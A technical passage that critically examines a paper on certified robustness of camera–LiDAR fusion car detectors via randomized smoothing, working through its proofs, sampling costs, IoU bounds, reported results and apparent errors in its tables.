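The derivation also uses Φ(t), the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0.

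Now fix some score t, and let A(z) be the probability that a noisy copy at pose z scores t or less. An appendix to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains the lemma behind the guarantee:

|Φ⁻¹(A(z)) − Φ⁻¹(A(α))| ≤ d.

After conversion by Φ⁻¹, the probability of a low score changes by no more than the input does. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.

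The reason is easiest to see when all low-scoring inputs lie beyond a flat boundary, s noise units from the current input. The probability A of a low score is then Φ(−s). A step of length d straight towards the boundary raises it to Φ(−s + d), so Φ⁻¹(A) rises by d. No other arrangement of low-scoring inputs makes it rise faster. For noise G with standard deviation 1, the slope of A in a direction e is the average of G · e over all noise values, counting those that do not lead to a low score as zero. For a given A, this average is greatest when the low scores occur at the largest values of G · e, which is the case with a flat boundary. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(A)), where φ is the density of the normal distribution. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at A is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(A)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(A) in any direction, which is the product of these two slopes, never exceeds 1.

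The confidence bound follows in three steps.

1. Set q_low = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d), and let t be any score just below h_q_low at pose α. By the definition of the percentile, A(α) ≤ q_low.
2. By the lemma, Φ⁻¹(A(z)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(A(α)) + d ≤ Φ⁻¹(q_low) + d = Φ⁻¹(q). Therefore A(z) ≤ q.
3. At pose z, a noisy copy scores t or less with probability at most q, so h_q at z is at least t. Since t can be as close to h_q_low at α as we like, h_q at z is at least h_q_low at α.

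For example, if d = 0.49 and q = 0.5 (the median), then q_low = Φ(−0.49) ≈ 0.31. If at most 31% of the noisy copies score below 0.8 at α, then at most half score below 0.8 at z, so the median at z is at least 0.8.

In the longer version of the paper, which includes the proofs, the inequality in the second step is reversed. In the notation used here, Huang and colleagues write that Φ⁻¹(A(z)) is at least Φ⁻¹(q_low) − d, and then equate the right-hand side with Φ⁻¹(q). But the right-hand side equals Φ⁻¹(q) − 2d, because d has been subtracted twice. The proof also needs an upper limit on the share of low scores. In the example, a lower limit would mean only that at least 16% of the copies at z score low, which is still true if all of them do. Replacing "≥" with "≤" and "− d" with "+ d" corrects the proof, so the theorem stands.

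Chiang and colleagues chose the median because the guarantee for a mean depends on the full range of possible outputs. If every noisy copy at α scores exactly 0.9 and d is again 0.49, the 31st percentile is also 0.9, so the median at z is at least 0.9. The mean is only guaranteed to be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.49) ≈ 0.79, which is below the threshold. The difference is much larger for positions. If a box centre could lie anywhere between −40 m and 40 m and every copy places it at 0, the mean is only guaranteed to stay within about 15 m of 0, while the median is guaranteed to stay at 0.

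### From one pose to the whole range

Huang and colleagues cover a whole range by dividing it into small cells. Rotations of up to 30° to either side give 600 cells of 0.1°, and shifts from 10 m to 15 m give 500 cells of 1 cm. The boundaries between cells are the grid points α_1, α_2 and so on.

Let M_x be the furthest that the image at any pose in S can be from the image at its grid point, and M_p the same for the point cloud. The theorem for the confidence score then states that, for every z in S,

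h_q at z  ≥  the lowest value of h_q_low at any grid point,

where q_low = Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²) ).

This is the earlier bound with the largest possible distance in place of d. The square root appears again below, so call it D.

M_x and M_p cover infinitely many poses, so they cannot be computed by checking each one. The method therefore assumes that no two poses within a small cell produce inputs that differ more than the inputs at the cell's ends. M_x is then no greater than the largest difference between images at neighbouring grid points, and the same holds for M_p, so both limits require only a finite number of comparisons. There is serious doubt about whether real sensor data satisfy this assumption, because the data jump at a car's outline.

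The proof requires a single grid point that is close enough for both sensors, but the definitions of M_x and M_p don't guarantee one. M_x is the distance to the grid point with the most similar image, and M_p is the distance to the one with the most similar point cloud, which could be a different point. The lemma about cells closes this small gap because its proof measures both distances from the same end of the cell.

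With several parameters, the lemma sums the largest changes along each. Certifying rotation and shift together at the same resolution would take 600 × 500 = 300,000 cells.

The theorem uses the largest change anywhere in the range, but the published pseudocode calculates the change separately for each cell. This is equally valid, since each cell is itself a small range, and it gives a better result because a large change in the inputs in one cell weakens the guarantee there but not in the other 499.

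### An example with 500 LiDAR points

The car in the earlier examples returned about 490 LiDAR points from 15 m away. Suppose that it returns 500, that each of them moves by 0.01 m from one grid point to the next, and that nothing else in the scan changes. Then

M_p = √(500 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.224,

which is 0.447 in noise units if σ_p is 0.5. Suppose also that the image term M_x/σ_x is 0.2. Then

D = √(0.2² + 0.447²) ≈ 0.49  and  q_low = Φ(−0.49) ≈ 0.31.

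The guaranteed median within this cell is therefore the 31st percentile at the grid point.

By the same calculation, the guarantee weakens as the LiDAR records more points on the target, even though a dense scan normally makes detection easier. This is because moving more points by the same amount is a larger change in the input. At 10 m, where the car returns about 1,090 points, the same movement of 1 cm lowers the percentile to the 25th. The densest of the newer LiDARs described earlier would record about 7,000 points at that distance, and the guarantee would drop to the 5th percentile. However, a detector can average out more noise when it has more points, so engineers may be able to increase σ_p, which reduces D.

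A jump at the car's outline has a far greater effect. If a single return switches from the car to the road 15 m behind it, M_p is at least 15, or 30 noise units. The percentile is then effectively zero, and the cell has no useful guarantee.

### Estimating the percentile from 1,000 runs

The 31st percentile of a neural network's noisy scores cannot be calculated exactly, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 noisy copies at the left end of each cell. They sort the scores and pick one whose rank is low enough that it almost certainly lies at or below the true percentile.

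The binomial distribution gives the right rank. On average, 312 of the 1,000 scores lie below the true percentile in the example (q_low is 0.312 before rounding), with a standard deviation of 14.7. The kth lowest score is a safe lower bound if at least k of the 1,000 scores fall below the percentile, which happens with probability

Σ C(n, j) · q_low^j · (1 − q_low)^(n − j),  summed from j = k to n,

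where n = 1,000 and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The software looks for the largest k at which this probability is still high enough.

The confidence needed for each cell's bound depends on the number of cells. An overall confidence of 95% allows a 5% chance of error. If each of the 500 cells had its own 5% allowance, about 25 of the bounds could be too high. Dividing the allowance among the cells leaves 0.05/500 = 0.0001 for each, which corresponds to 3.72 standard deviations. The rank is then about 312 − 3.72 × 14.7, or 257. The certificate holds if the 257th lowest score is at least 0.8 at every grid point, which means that at least 744 of the 1,000 noisy copies must score 0.8 or more at each point.

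(The pseudocode divides a number called α by the number of cells and then treats the result as a confidence level. This must be a slip, because only the permitted error should shrink. The calculation here divides the error.)

With the full 5% in each cell, the rank would be 288 instead of 257. The stricter rank of 257 ensures that all 500 bounds hold at once, which matters for reporting the distances at which the detector is weak. A single guarantee for the whole range does not need this. It uses the lowest of the 500 bounds, which can be too optimistic only if the bound fails in the cell that contains the true worst pose. The probability of that is the allowance for one cell, so Huang and colleagues' guarantee is more cautious than necessary.

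The table shows how cell width affects the example if the changes in the image and the point cloud are proportional to the width and the detector still runs 1,000 times per cell.

| Cell width | Number of cells | D | Percentile at the grid point | Rank of the score that must reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1,000 | 0.24 | 40th | about 343 |
| 1 cm | 500 | 0.49 | 31st | about 257 |
| 2 cm | 250 | 0.98 | 16th | about 123 |
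| 5 cm | 100 | 2.45 | 0.7th | none |

Cells of 5 cm give no certificate, because even the lowest of 1,000 scores is not reliably below the 0.7th percentile. Cells of half a centimetre make the requirement less strict but double the computing time. Drawing the noisy copies at the middle of each 1 cm cell instead of its left end would also make it less strict, without any extra runs of the detector. No pose would then be more than half a cell from the point where the copies are drawn, and the required rank would rise to about 345.

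### The cost of running the detector so often

Computing the rotation certificate for one scene takes 600 × 1,000 = 600,000 runs of the detector. An optimised fusion detector needs roughly 20 milliseconds per run on one graphics card, so one scene would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The 62 scenes in the rotation experiments would take almost nine days per detector. Huang and colleagues point out that engineers can do this work before the vehicle goes into service.

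They also describe the smoothed detector as efficient once it is in use. That claim is harder to accept, because the detector still has to process many noisy copies of every scan. With only 100 copies at 20 milliseconds each, one result would take 2 seconds on a single card, while a new LiDAR scan arrives every 0.1 seconds. Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that using 2,000 copies per image multiplied the computation in their evaluation by 2,000.

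Using fewer copies on the road also makes the computed median a less accurate estimate of the exact median over all possible noise, which is what the certificate covers. For example, if 60% of all possible copies score above 0.8, the exact median is also above 0.8, but the median of 100 random copies still falls below 0.8 about 3% of the time.

Faster methods are under development. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the random sampling with a direct calculation and reports that certification takes almost ten times less computation. The experiments cover image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture and are easier to certify than fusion detectors.

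### Intervals for the seven box numbers

The IoU certificate starts from the same theorem but applies it to the box. Each of the seven numbers has its own median over the noisy copies. A number can be wrong in either direction, so each needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. The upper limit uses the raised percentile

q_high = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + D).

In the example, the median of each number lies between its 31st and 69th percentiles at the grid point. With 1,000 copies, the interval runs from about the 257th lowest value to the 744th.

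Because the software takes each median separately, the smoothed box can combine the length from one noisy copy with the yaw from another, and may not match any box the detector produced. Yaw also needs a suitable zero direction. If yaw runs from 0° to 360° and the detector estimates 1° for half the copies and 359° for the other half, the interval covers nearly the whole circle even though the estimates differ by only 2°.

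The theorem, as the paper states it, gives one interval for each number describing the box, covering the whole range S. This would be useless for rotations of up to 30° to either side, because the yaw of a good box has to follow the car, so its interval would be at least 60° wide. The pseudocode avoids this by calculating a separate IoU bound for every cell and keeping the lowest.

Each cell now depends on 14 limits, two for each number, and the pseudocode does not appear to divide the allowed error probability among them. The 95% confidence still holds, because the lowest IoU bound can be too high only if one of the 14 limits fails in the cell that contains the worst pose. With an allowed error probability of 0.0001 per limit, the chance of that is at most 0.14%.

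### From the intervals to an IoU

The seven intervals describe a set of possible boxes, and the certificate requires the lowest IoU that any of them can have with the true box. Huang and colleagues calculate the smallest possible intersection and the largest possible union separately, then divide the intersection by the union, instead of searching for the box with the lowest IoU.

They look at the scene from above and consider the boxes' footprints. Each corner of a footprint can lie anywhere within a small rectangle, which follows from the intervals for the centre and the yaw. The researchers draw the tightest convex outline around all four rectangles. This envelope contains every possible footprint of a given size. No footprint can extend beyond the true one by more than the envelope does, so the overlap is at least the footprint's area minus the part of the envelope that lies outside the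 true footprint. (Two lines of the printed proof have "min" where this argument needs "max".)

Let w, h and l be the true width, height and length. A minus sign marks the lower limit of the predicted value and a plus sign the upper limit. The bound is

IoU ≥ h₁ · (w₋ · l₋ − A₋) / [ w · h · l + w₊ · h₊ · l₊ − h₂ · (w₊ · l₊ − A₊) ].

A₋ is the area by which the envelope of the smallest possible footprints extends beyond the true footprint, and A₊ is the corresponding area for the largest possible footprints. h₁ is the smallest possible vertical overlap between the true box and a box of height h₋, and h₂ is the same for a box of height h₊. If the overlap in the numerator is negative, the guaranteed IoU is zero.

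A typical car is 1.8 m wide and 4.5 m long, so its footprint is 8.1 m². If its size, height and yaw are known exactly, but its centre is uncertain by up to 0.1 m to either side and 0.2 m forward or back, the worst possible box is off by the full amount in both directions. That box shares 1.7 × 4.3 = 7.31 m² with the true footprint, which gives an IoU of 7.31 / (16.2 − 7.31) = 0.82.

The envelope around all these boxes measures 2.0 by 4.9 m, or 9.8 m², so 1.7 m² of it lies outside the true 8.1 m² footprint. The guaranteed overlap is 8.1 − 1.7 = 6.4 m², and the guaranteed IoU is 6.4 / (16.2 − 6.4) = 0.65. This is below the actual minimum because a box shifted forward and left extends past the footprint only on those two sides, by 0.79 m² in total, while the envelope extends past it on all four.

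The next table repeats the calculation for other kinds of uncertainty, again for the example car.

| What is uncertain | True worst IoU | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, by 0.1 m sideways and 0.2 m lengthwise | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Yaw, by 5° either way | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Length, between 4.3 m and 4.7 m | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Centre and yaw together, by the same amounts | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The last row is the most important, because in practice several numbers are uncertain at once. A detector whose worst box has an IoU of 0.80 would fail to get a certificate even for 0.5, so a failed IoU certificate is weak evidence that the detector's boxes are bad. If only the yaw is uncertain, the method can guarantee an IoU of 0.5 only when the yaw is known to within 6.6°, although a box that is 30° off still has an IoU of 0.55. If only the centre is uncertain, and twice as uncertain lengthwise as sideways,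 it must be known to within about 5 cm sideways and 11 cm lengthwise to guarantee an IoU of 0.8.

Simple cases allow a tighter bound. For upright boxes in an image, Chiang and colleagues find the exact worst IoU by checking the 16 boxes whose edges all lie at the ends of their intervals. This method would give the correct 0.82 in the first row of the table. It does not work directly for boxes that can rotate, because the worst yaw may lie inside its interval rather than at an end.

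### The true box also moves

In Huang and colleagues' IoU theorem, the true box is single and fixed, but when the target turns or moves away, its true box moves with it.

The researchers must have updated the true box for each cell. If they had left it at 10 m, a perfect prediction for a car at 15 m would not overlap it, because the car is shorter than the 5 m shift. No detector could then have received an IoU certificate for the full range, but they report that some did.

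For each cell, the pseudocode passes only one true box to the function that calculates the IoU bound. The target's position can vary by up to 1 cm within the cell, or its angle by up to 0.1°, so strictly speaking the proof does not cover every pose in the cell.

The gap in the proof is small and easy to bound. The quantity 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, so moving the true box can change its IoU with the predicted box by at most 1 minus the IoU between its old and new positions. For the example car, this limit is 0.0044 for a shift of 1 cm and 0.0025 for a turn of 0.1°. Subtracting 0.005 from every IoU bound would repair the proof for a car of this size, and would change the result only for scenes whose bound is just above the threshold.

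## What certification found for five detectors

Huang and colleagues tested COMMIT on five detectors in the CARLA simulator. MonoCon uses only the camera, SECOND uses only the LiDAR, and CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net combine both. For rotations of up to 30° to either side, the paper's introduction reports guaranteed detection in every scene and a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.5 in 53.23% of scenes. The detection result is for FocalsConv, which had no IoU guarantee in any scene. The IoU result is for CLOCs, which had guaranteed detection in 50.00% of scenes.

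### The 62 test scenes

All scenes come from Town01, one of CARLA's maps. The detectors trained on 3,500 simulated frames from this map, and all five reached an average precision of 100% on the test frames. On the real recordings in KITTI, however, the scores that Huang and colleagues quote for cars of moderate difficulty range from 19.03 for MonoCon to 85.9 for MVX-Net.

For the certificates, the researchers placed the ego vehicle at 15 random spots on the map, with the target directly ahead. They varied the target's colour and added or removed buildings and pedestrians, which gave 62 scenes for each transformation. The longer version of the paper shows that only the blue car appears at all 15 spots. The red and black cars appear at four, so those four spots account for 40 of the 62 scenes.

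This limits what we can conclude from a score of 100%. If a detector passes 62 independent scenes, we can say with 95% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 5% of similar scenes. If scenes from the same spot tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 15 independent scenes, and we can say only that it would fail in fewer than 18%.

Huang and colleagues chose 30° because a car that changes lanes usually turns by less than that. They chose the distances after a trial in which all the detectors located the car accurately below 10 m but much less accurately by 15 m. The shift results therefore cover the distances at which these particular detectors begin to fail.

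### Results for the full ranges

The certificates use the steps of 0.1° and 1 cm described in the previous section. For comparison, the researchers also searched for the worst pose in steps of 0.01° and 1 mm. In the tables, "attacked" means the worst pose this search found, first for the ordinary detector and then for the smoothed one. All values are percentages of the 62 scenes.

Rotation of up to 30° to either side:

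| Detector | Undisturbed (both measures) | Confidence ≥ 0.8: attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Certified | IoU ≥ 0.5: attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 100 | 32.26 | 80.65 | 75.81 | 0.00 | 3.23 | 0.00 |
| SECOND | 100 | 1.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 51.61 | 54.84 | 0.00 |
| CLOCs | 100 | 3.23 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 80.65 | 98.39 | 53.23 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 98.39 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
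| MVX-Net | 100 | 3.23 | 93.55 | 99.71 (an error) | 75.81 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Distance from 10 m to 15 m:

| Detector | Undisturbed (both measures) | Confidence ≥ 0.8: attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Certified | IoU ≥ 0.5: attacked | Smoothed, attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 100 | 27.42 | 27.42 | 27.42 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| SECOND | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.65 | 80.65 | 0.00 |
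| CLOCs | 100 | 64.52 | 83.87 | 61.29 | 80.65 | 80.65 | 48.39 |
| FocalsConv | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.06 | 0.00 |
| MVX-Net | 100 | 20.97 | 95.16 | 85.48 | 96.77 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Smoothing made some detectors much more robust. Over the full range of rotations, MVX-Net's detection rate rose from 3.23% to 93.55%. For CLOCs, the effect depended on the range. With rotations of up to 20°, the ordinary version kept its confidence above 0.8 in every scene, while the smoothed version did so in only half of them. With rotations of up to 30°, the ordinary version did so in 3.23% of scenes and the smoothed version still did in 50.00%. An engineer who adopts smoothing to obtain a certificate may therefore get a detector that is less robust to small rotations. Part of the difference between the versions probably comes from training, because the smoothed detectors were also trained on noisy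 data.

Huang and colleagues describe the certificates as tight in many cases, meaning that the guaranteed result is close to the worst one found. This is true for detection under rotation, where the gap at 30° is at most 5 percentage points, but not for shifts. Between 10 m and 12 m, FocalsConv's confidence stayed above 0.8 in 96.77% of scenes in the search, but only 4.84% received a certificate. In the roughly 92% of scenes that passed the search without being certified, confidence may fall too low at an untested distance, or the bound may be too weak.

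A finer grid did not help much, at least for rotation. On 15 of the scenes, the researchers compared 0.1° cells with a grid that divides every range into 600 cells, each 0.033° wide when the range is 10° to either side. The only figure that changed was for FocalsConv at the low IoU threshold of 0.3, where two more scenes received a certificate with the finer grid.

### How many scenes passed both tests

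Together, the two certificates show that a detector has found the target. Huang and colleagues do not report how many scenes received both, but their figures put limits on that number.

Over the full range of rotations, CLOCs received detection certificates in 31 of 62 scenes and IoU certificates in 33, so between 2 and 31 scenes received both. Over the full range of distances, from 10 m to 15 m, between 6 and 30 scenes received both. The other four detectors did not receive both certificates for any scene over either full range, because each received no certificates of at least one kind.

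CLOCs did much better when rotations were limited to 10°. It received an IoU certificate in all 62 scenes and also a detection certificate in 55 of them (89%). This is probably the strongest result in the paper, although the headline figures are for 30°.

The method's IoU bound is so loose that a detector can score zero for certified IoU even if its boxes are good enough. This may well be the case for the smoothed MVX-Net, which received no IoU certificate even for the smallest ranges. The search found no pose at which its IoU fell below 0.5, in any scene or under either transformation.

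Once the range reached 15° to either side, the search found an angle in every scene at which the smoothed FocalsConv detector's IoU fell below 0.5, though never below 0.3. A wrong heading alone cannot explain this, because a box whose heading was off by 15° but was otherwise perfect would have an IoU of 0.72 for the example car. FocalsConv must also have misjudged the car's position or size.

No detector received a rotation certificate for an IoU much above 0.6, according to the longer version of the paper. Every detector would therefore score zero at KITTI's usual threshold for cars, 0.7. Because the bound is loose, it is impossible to tell how much of this is due to the detectors.

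### Does fusion make detection more robust?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor detectors. For detection under rotation, they point out that FocalsConv did better than MonoCon, and CLOCs did better than SECOND. The comparison between CLOCs and SECOND is more informative because CLOCs uses SECOND as its LiDAR branch, while FocalsConv and MonoCon are unrelated designs. MonoCon also did better than CLOCs, with 75.81% against 50.00%, although it uses only a camera.

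The detectors' ranking changes with the confidence threshold. The next table gives the share of scenes with a detection certificate for rotations of up to 30°, at three thresholds. These figures come from the longer version of the paper, which does not cover MVX-Net.

| Detector | Confidence ≥ 0.2 | Confidence ≥ 0.5 | Confidence ≥ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 91.94% | 91.94% | 75.81% |
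| SECOND (LiDAR) | 100.00% | 62.90% | 0.00% |
| CLOCs (both) | 98.39% | 67.74% | 50.00% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

At a threshold of 0.5, MonoCon is well ahead of CLOCs, which is only three scenes ahead of SECOND. At 0.2, SECOND passes every scene and CLOCs passes all but one. SECOND passes no scenes at 0.8 because its smoothed confidence scores are lower than those of the other detectors, not because it overlooks the car. An engineer would probably choose a lower threshold for it. For a fair comparison, each detector would need a threshold that produces the same number of false alarms, but Huang and colleagues do not report false alarms for the certified scenes.

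The IoU results under rotation do not consistently favour fusion either. Up to 10°, the fusion detector CLOCs and the LiDAR-only detector SECOND were both certified in every scene. At 15° and 20°, SECOND was still certified in every scene, while CLOCs fell to 87.10% and then 69.35%. At 25°, CLOCs was certified in 67.74% of scenes and SECOND in none. There is some doubt about SECOND's figures.

The evidence for fusion is stronger when the car moves away. Over the full range of distances, MVX-Net received detection certificates in 85.48% of scenes and CLOCs in 61.29%, compared with 27.42% for MonoCon and none for SECOND. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, CLOCs received them in every scene and MonoCon in 48.39%. Only CLOCs received any IoU certificates for the full range.

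FocalsConv, however, did worse than either single-sensor detector. In 57 of the 62 scenes, the search found a distance at which even the ordinary version produced no box with a confidence of 0.2. This is surprising because 15 m is close range for a LiDAR and FocalsConv scores 85.22 on KITTI. Together, the results do not support a general advantage for fusion, but they do support another of Huang and colleagues' conclusions, that how a detector combines its sensors makes a large difference.

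### Doubling the noise

The researchers repeated the rotation experiment with the noise level raised from 0.25 to 0.5, the level they had used for shifts. The table gives the share of scenes in which the smoothed detectors kept a confidence of at least 0.8 for rotations of up to 30°.

| Detector | Noise 0.25: attacked | Certified | Noise 0.5: attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 80.65% | 75.81% | 32.26% | 30.65% |
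| SECOND | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CLOCs | 50.00% | 50.00% | 95.16% | 79.03% |
| FocalsConv | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

CLOCs' certified result rose 29 points and MonoCon's fell 45, which reversed their order. Ranking detectors at a single noise level is therefore unreliable. The noise level alone does not explain FocalsConv's failure under shift, because its detection rate under rotation was still 100% at the same level.

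Huang and colleagues suggest that more noise can lower the certified detection rate over small ranges but raise it over large ones, especially for a stable detector such as CLOCs. The results for CLOCs fit this pattern, with a slight fall at 10° and a rise at every larger range, but MonoCon's rate fell at every range.

For CLOCs, the gap between the certified and attacked results grew from zero to 16 points with more noise, although more noise also tightens the guarantee and should narrow that gap. The improvement in CLOCs must therefore have come from the smoothed detector itself, which handled turned cars much better after training with more noise.

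The noise level also affects the bounding boxes. For rotations of up to 20°, more noise raised CLOCs' certified IoU rate from 69.35% to 91.93% and lowered SECOND's from 100% to 0%.

MonoCon's results at the higher noise level need checking. At all five ranges and all six thresholds for confidence and IoU, the smoothed detector has exactly the same attacked score as the ordinary one. All 30 pairs of figures for shifts also match. Retraining and smoothing would normally change the results for at least a few scenes, so someone may have copied a column.

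### Explanations that remain conjecture

Huang and colleagues offer several reasons for these results, usually with a "might" or a "could". They did not run experiments to test them.

They suggest that FocalsConv failed under shift because it depends heavily on image features and a shift changes the image and the point cloud at the same time. But a rotation also changes both, and FocalsConv still detected the car in every scene. Adding images also barely changed its KITTI score for cars in the tests by Chen and colleagues, though it may have learned to rely on images more in the simulator. Running it on the same scenes without the camera would show whether it did.

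They attribute CLOCs' advantage over SECOND to the camera's 2D detector adding candidates that the LiDAR detector had ignored. This is hard to reconcile with CLOCs' design, because it can only re-score boxes that its LiDAR branch has proposed. More likely, a matching 2D box raises the score of a LiDAR candidate that had scored too low. SECOND's results fit this explanation, because at a threshold of 0.2 it received a certificate for every scene under both transformations.

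The remaining explanations concern individual scenes. In one, MonoCon failed to detect the car at angles above 20°, possibly because a puddle and some distant trees had a similar colour. In two others, SECOND failed when benches or grass were close to the car. Huang and colleagues varied the car's colour and surroundings to study such effects and could have compared success rates between the groups, but their published tables combine all the scenes except the 15 used to compare the two grids.

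### Errors in the published figures

Some of the figures cannot be correct. The clearest example is MVX-Net's certified detection rate of 99.71% for rotations of up to 30°. With 62 scenes, the nearest possible values are 98.39% and 100%. A certified rate should also not exceed the same smoothed detector's rate under attack, which is 93.55%, so the correct figure is probably 93.55% or lower. The longer version does not include MVX-Net, so its tables don't give the correct figure.

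SECOND's IoU results matter more for the comparison with fusion. The main table gives it a certified rate of 100% for rotations of up to 10°, 15° and 20°, but Huang and colleagues give 0% for all ranges in the grid comparison, which uses 15 of the same 62 scenes. These results conflict, because if all 62 scenes had passed, these 15 would have too. The zeros match SECOND's results at the higher noise level, so the grid comparison table may mix results from two experiments.

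The figures for shifts conflict in a similar way. The main table gives SECOND the same attacked IoU rates as CLOCs at every range, ending at 80.65% for both the ordinary and the smoothed version. The appendix gives SECOND 87.10% and 100% instead. If the appendix is right, SECOND placed its boxes more reliably than CLOCs did, and CLOCs did better only on the certificates.

The figures for CLOCs with more noise contain a logical error. Its certified rate for an IoU of at least 0.3 rises from 95.16% at 25° to 98.39% at 30°. A guarantee for the 30° range also covers the 25° range, so it cannot hold in more scenes than the guarantee for 25°. The smoothed and certified IoU figures at 30° are identical to those from the experiment with less noise, probably because of another copying error. The effect of more noise on CLOCs' boxes at 30° is therefore unknown.

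Other mistakes affect only the text:

- The introduction puts the gain in certified detection at 25.19 points. The difference between FocalsConv's 100% and MonoCon's 75.81% is 24.19.
- The text ranks CLOCs above MVX-Net under shift for both detection and IoU, but MVX-Net's certified detection rate is 24 points higher.
- The KITTI score of 80.67 that the paper quotes for CLOCs with SECOND belongs to CLOCs with another LiDAR detector, PV-RCNN. Pang and colleagues reported 78.45 for the version with SECOND.

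The abstract also misstates the main comparison. It gives the advantage of fusion over single-sensor detectors as "at most" 48.39%, while an earlier abstract by Huang and colleagues, on a co-author's website, has "at least". Neither is right. If SECOND's figures in the main table are correct, then for an IoU of 0.5 under rotation, the best fusion detector ranges from 31 points below the best single-sensor detector at 20° to 68 points above it at 25°.

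Huang and colleagues promised to release the benchmark and their code once a conference accepted the paper. The publisher's page for the paper, dated April 2025, has no correction and no link to the code, and the co-author's page has no link either. No independent replication seems to have appeared. Without the code or the results for individual scenes, outside researchers cannot easily determine which of the conflicting figures are correct.

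## What the guarantee assumes about sensors, scene and simulator

Even when the published figures are correct, a certificate holds only if the assumptions behind its proof hold. Some of these assumptions are mathematical, such as how the sensor data change between two grid points. Others are about how closely the simulator, with its perfectly aligned sensors, resembles a real car on a real road.

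### The ends of each cell

Huang and colleagues assume that in any small enough cell, from a to b, the inputs at the two ends differ the most. For any two poses z₁ and z₂ in the cell,

‖T(z₁) − T(z₂)‖ ≤ ‖T(a) − T(b)‖,

where T stands for either the image or the point cloud.

Most sensor data should behave this way. If every pixel value and every coordinate only rises or only falls as the car turns from a to b, each one differs most between a and b, where the total difference is therefore also largest. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a turn of 0.1° moves the outline of the example car by about 0.14 pixels, so most pixel values should only rise or only fall.

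Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to prove, so they tested it. At six of their 15 spots, they picked random pairs of poses within short intervals and measured the distance between the images from each pair. They report that the images at the ends of an interval always differed at least as much as the random pairs did.

The test covers only images, but the sudden jumps occur in the LiDAR data. It also used rotation intervals 0.06° wide, narrower than the 0.1° cells in the certificates. If the assumption holds only up to 0.06°, a 60° range needs at least 1,000 cells instead of 600. The finer grid that the researchers tried on 15 scenes meets the 0.06° limit for ranges of up to 18° to either side.

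The assumption fails when a reading changes and then changes back within one cell. For example, if a car has a rod antenna 3 mm thick mounted 2 m behind its centre, turning the car by 0.1° moves the antenna 3.5 mm sideways. If the simulator treats a laser beam as a thin line, the beam can pass the antenna on one side at a, hit it in the middle of the cell and pass it on the other side at b. The readings at a and b then agree, but the reading in between is many metres shorter.

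Engineers could check for such reversals without random sampling. A simulated car consists of flat surfaces with known edges, so software can calculate the exact angles at which each beam crosses an edge. This would prove or disprove the assumption for the simulated car, though not for a real one.

### One return that jumps 10 m

If no reading reverses, the assumption can hold for the LiDAR too, but a jump at the car's outline still ruins the certificate, as in the earlier example of a 15 m jump. A single return that jumps by 10 m is enough. With σ_p = 0.5 and no other change,

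D = 10 / 0.5 = 20  and  q_low = Φ(−20) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹.

The certificate would depend on a score so low that only this tiny share of the noisy copies falls below it, and no feasible number of runs could estimate that score.

With 1,000 runs per cell, even the lowest score is a reliable bound only if D is at most about 2.36. That limit allows a single return to jump by at most 1.18 m at the noise level for shifts, or 0.59 m at the level for rotations, and only if the other points and the image stay the same. Adding noise would not solve this, because reducing D to 0.49, as in the earlier example, would take a σ_p of about 20 m.

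One stray point would hardly affect a detector that has 1,090 points on a car. The proof doesn't account for this because it uses Euclidean distance, which makes moving one point by 10 m a slightly larger change than moving all 1,090 by 30 cm.

Jumps are also too common to ignore. Between 10 m and 15 m, the rear face of the example car loses 17 of its 51 columns of returns, so up to 17 of the 500 cells contain a jump. A scene's guarantee is the lowest of its 500 bounds, so one cell with a jump is enough to make it worthless.

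### Which point matches which

By this reasoning, no detector that uses LiDAR should have received a certificate for the full range of distances. Yet at a confidence threshold of 0.2, SECOND received one in all 62 scenes. Either the simulated scans contained no large jumps, which is hard to believe, or the researchers measured the difference between two point clouds in a way that avoids them.

The paper does not explain how Huang and colleagues measured it. They define a point cloud as N unordered points, with the same N for every pose. Subtracting one scan from another requires matching each point in the first to a point in the second. In practice, the number of returns also changes, for example when a beam that used to hit the car goes into the sky instead.

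One solution is to match points by laser beam, with a placeholder for every beam that returns nothing. This keeps N fixed but preserves every jump. Another is to use the matching with the smallest total distance, which is valid if the detector ignores the order of the points. This can replace one long jump with a chain of short ones, in which each point moves to its neighbour's position. But to bring a 15 m jump below the limit of 1.18 m, the chain would need at least 162 equal steps, and there are unlikely to be that many suitably placed points.

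Two other methods would give small distances but invalid certificates. One moves the same stored points along with the car, which does not produce the scan a LiDAR would record. The other compares each point with the nearest one in the other scan. Several points can then be matched to the same point, and the result can be smaller than the distance the theorem requires.

Huang and colleagues do not appear to have released the code, which would settle the question. Until they do, the certificates for detectors that use LiDAR remain in doubt. MonoCon's certificates are unaffected because they depend only on images.

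### Both sensors at the same instant

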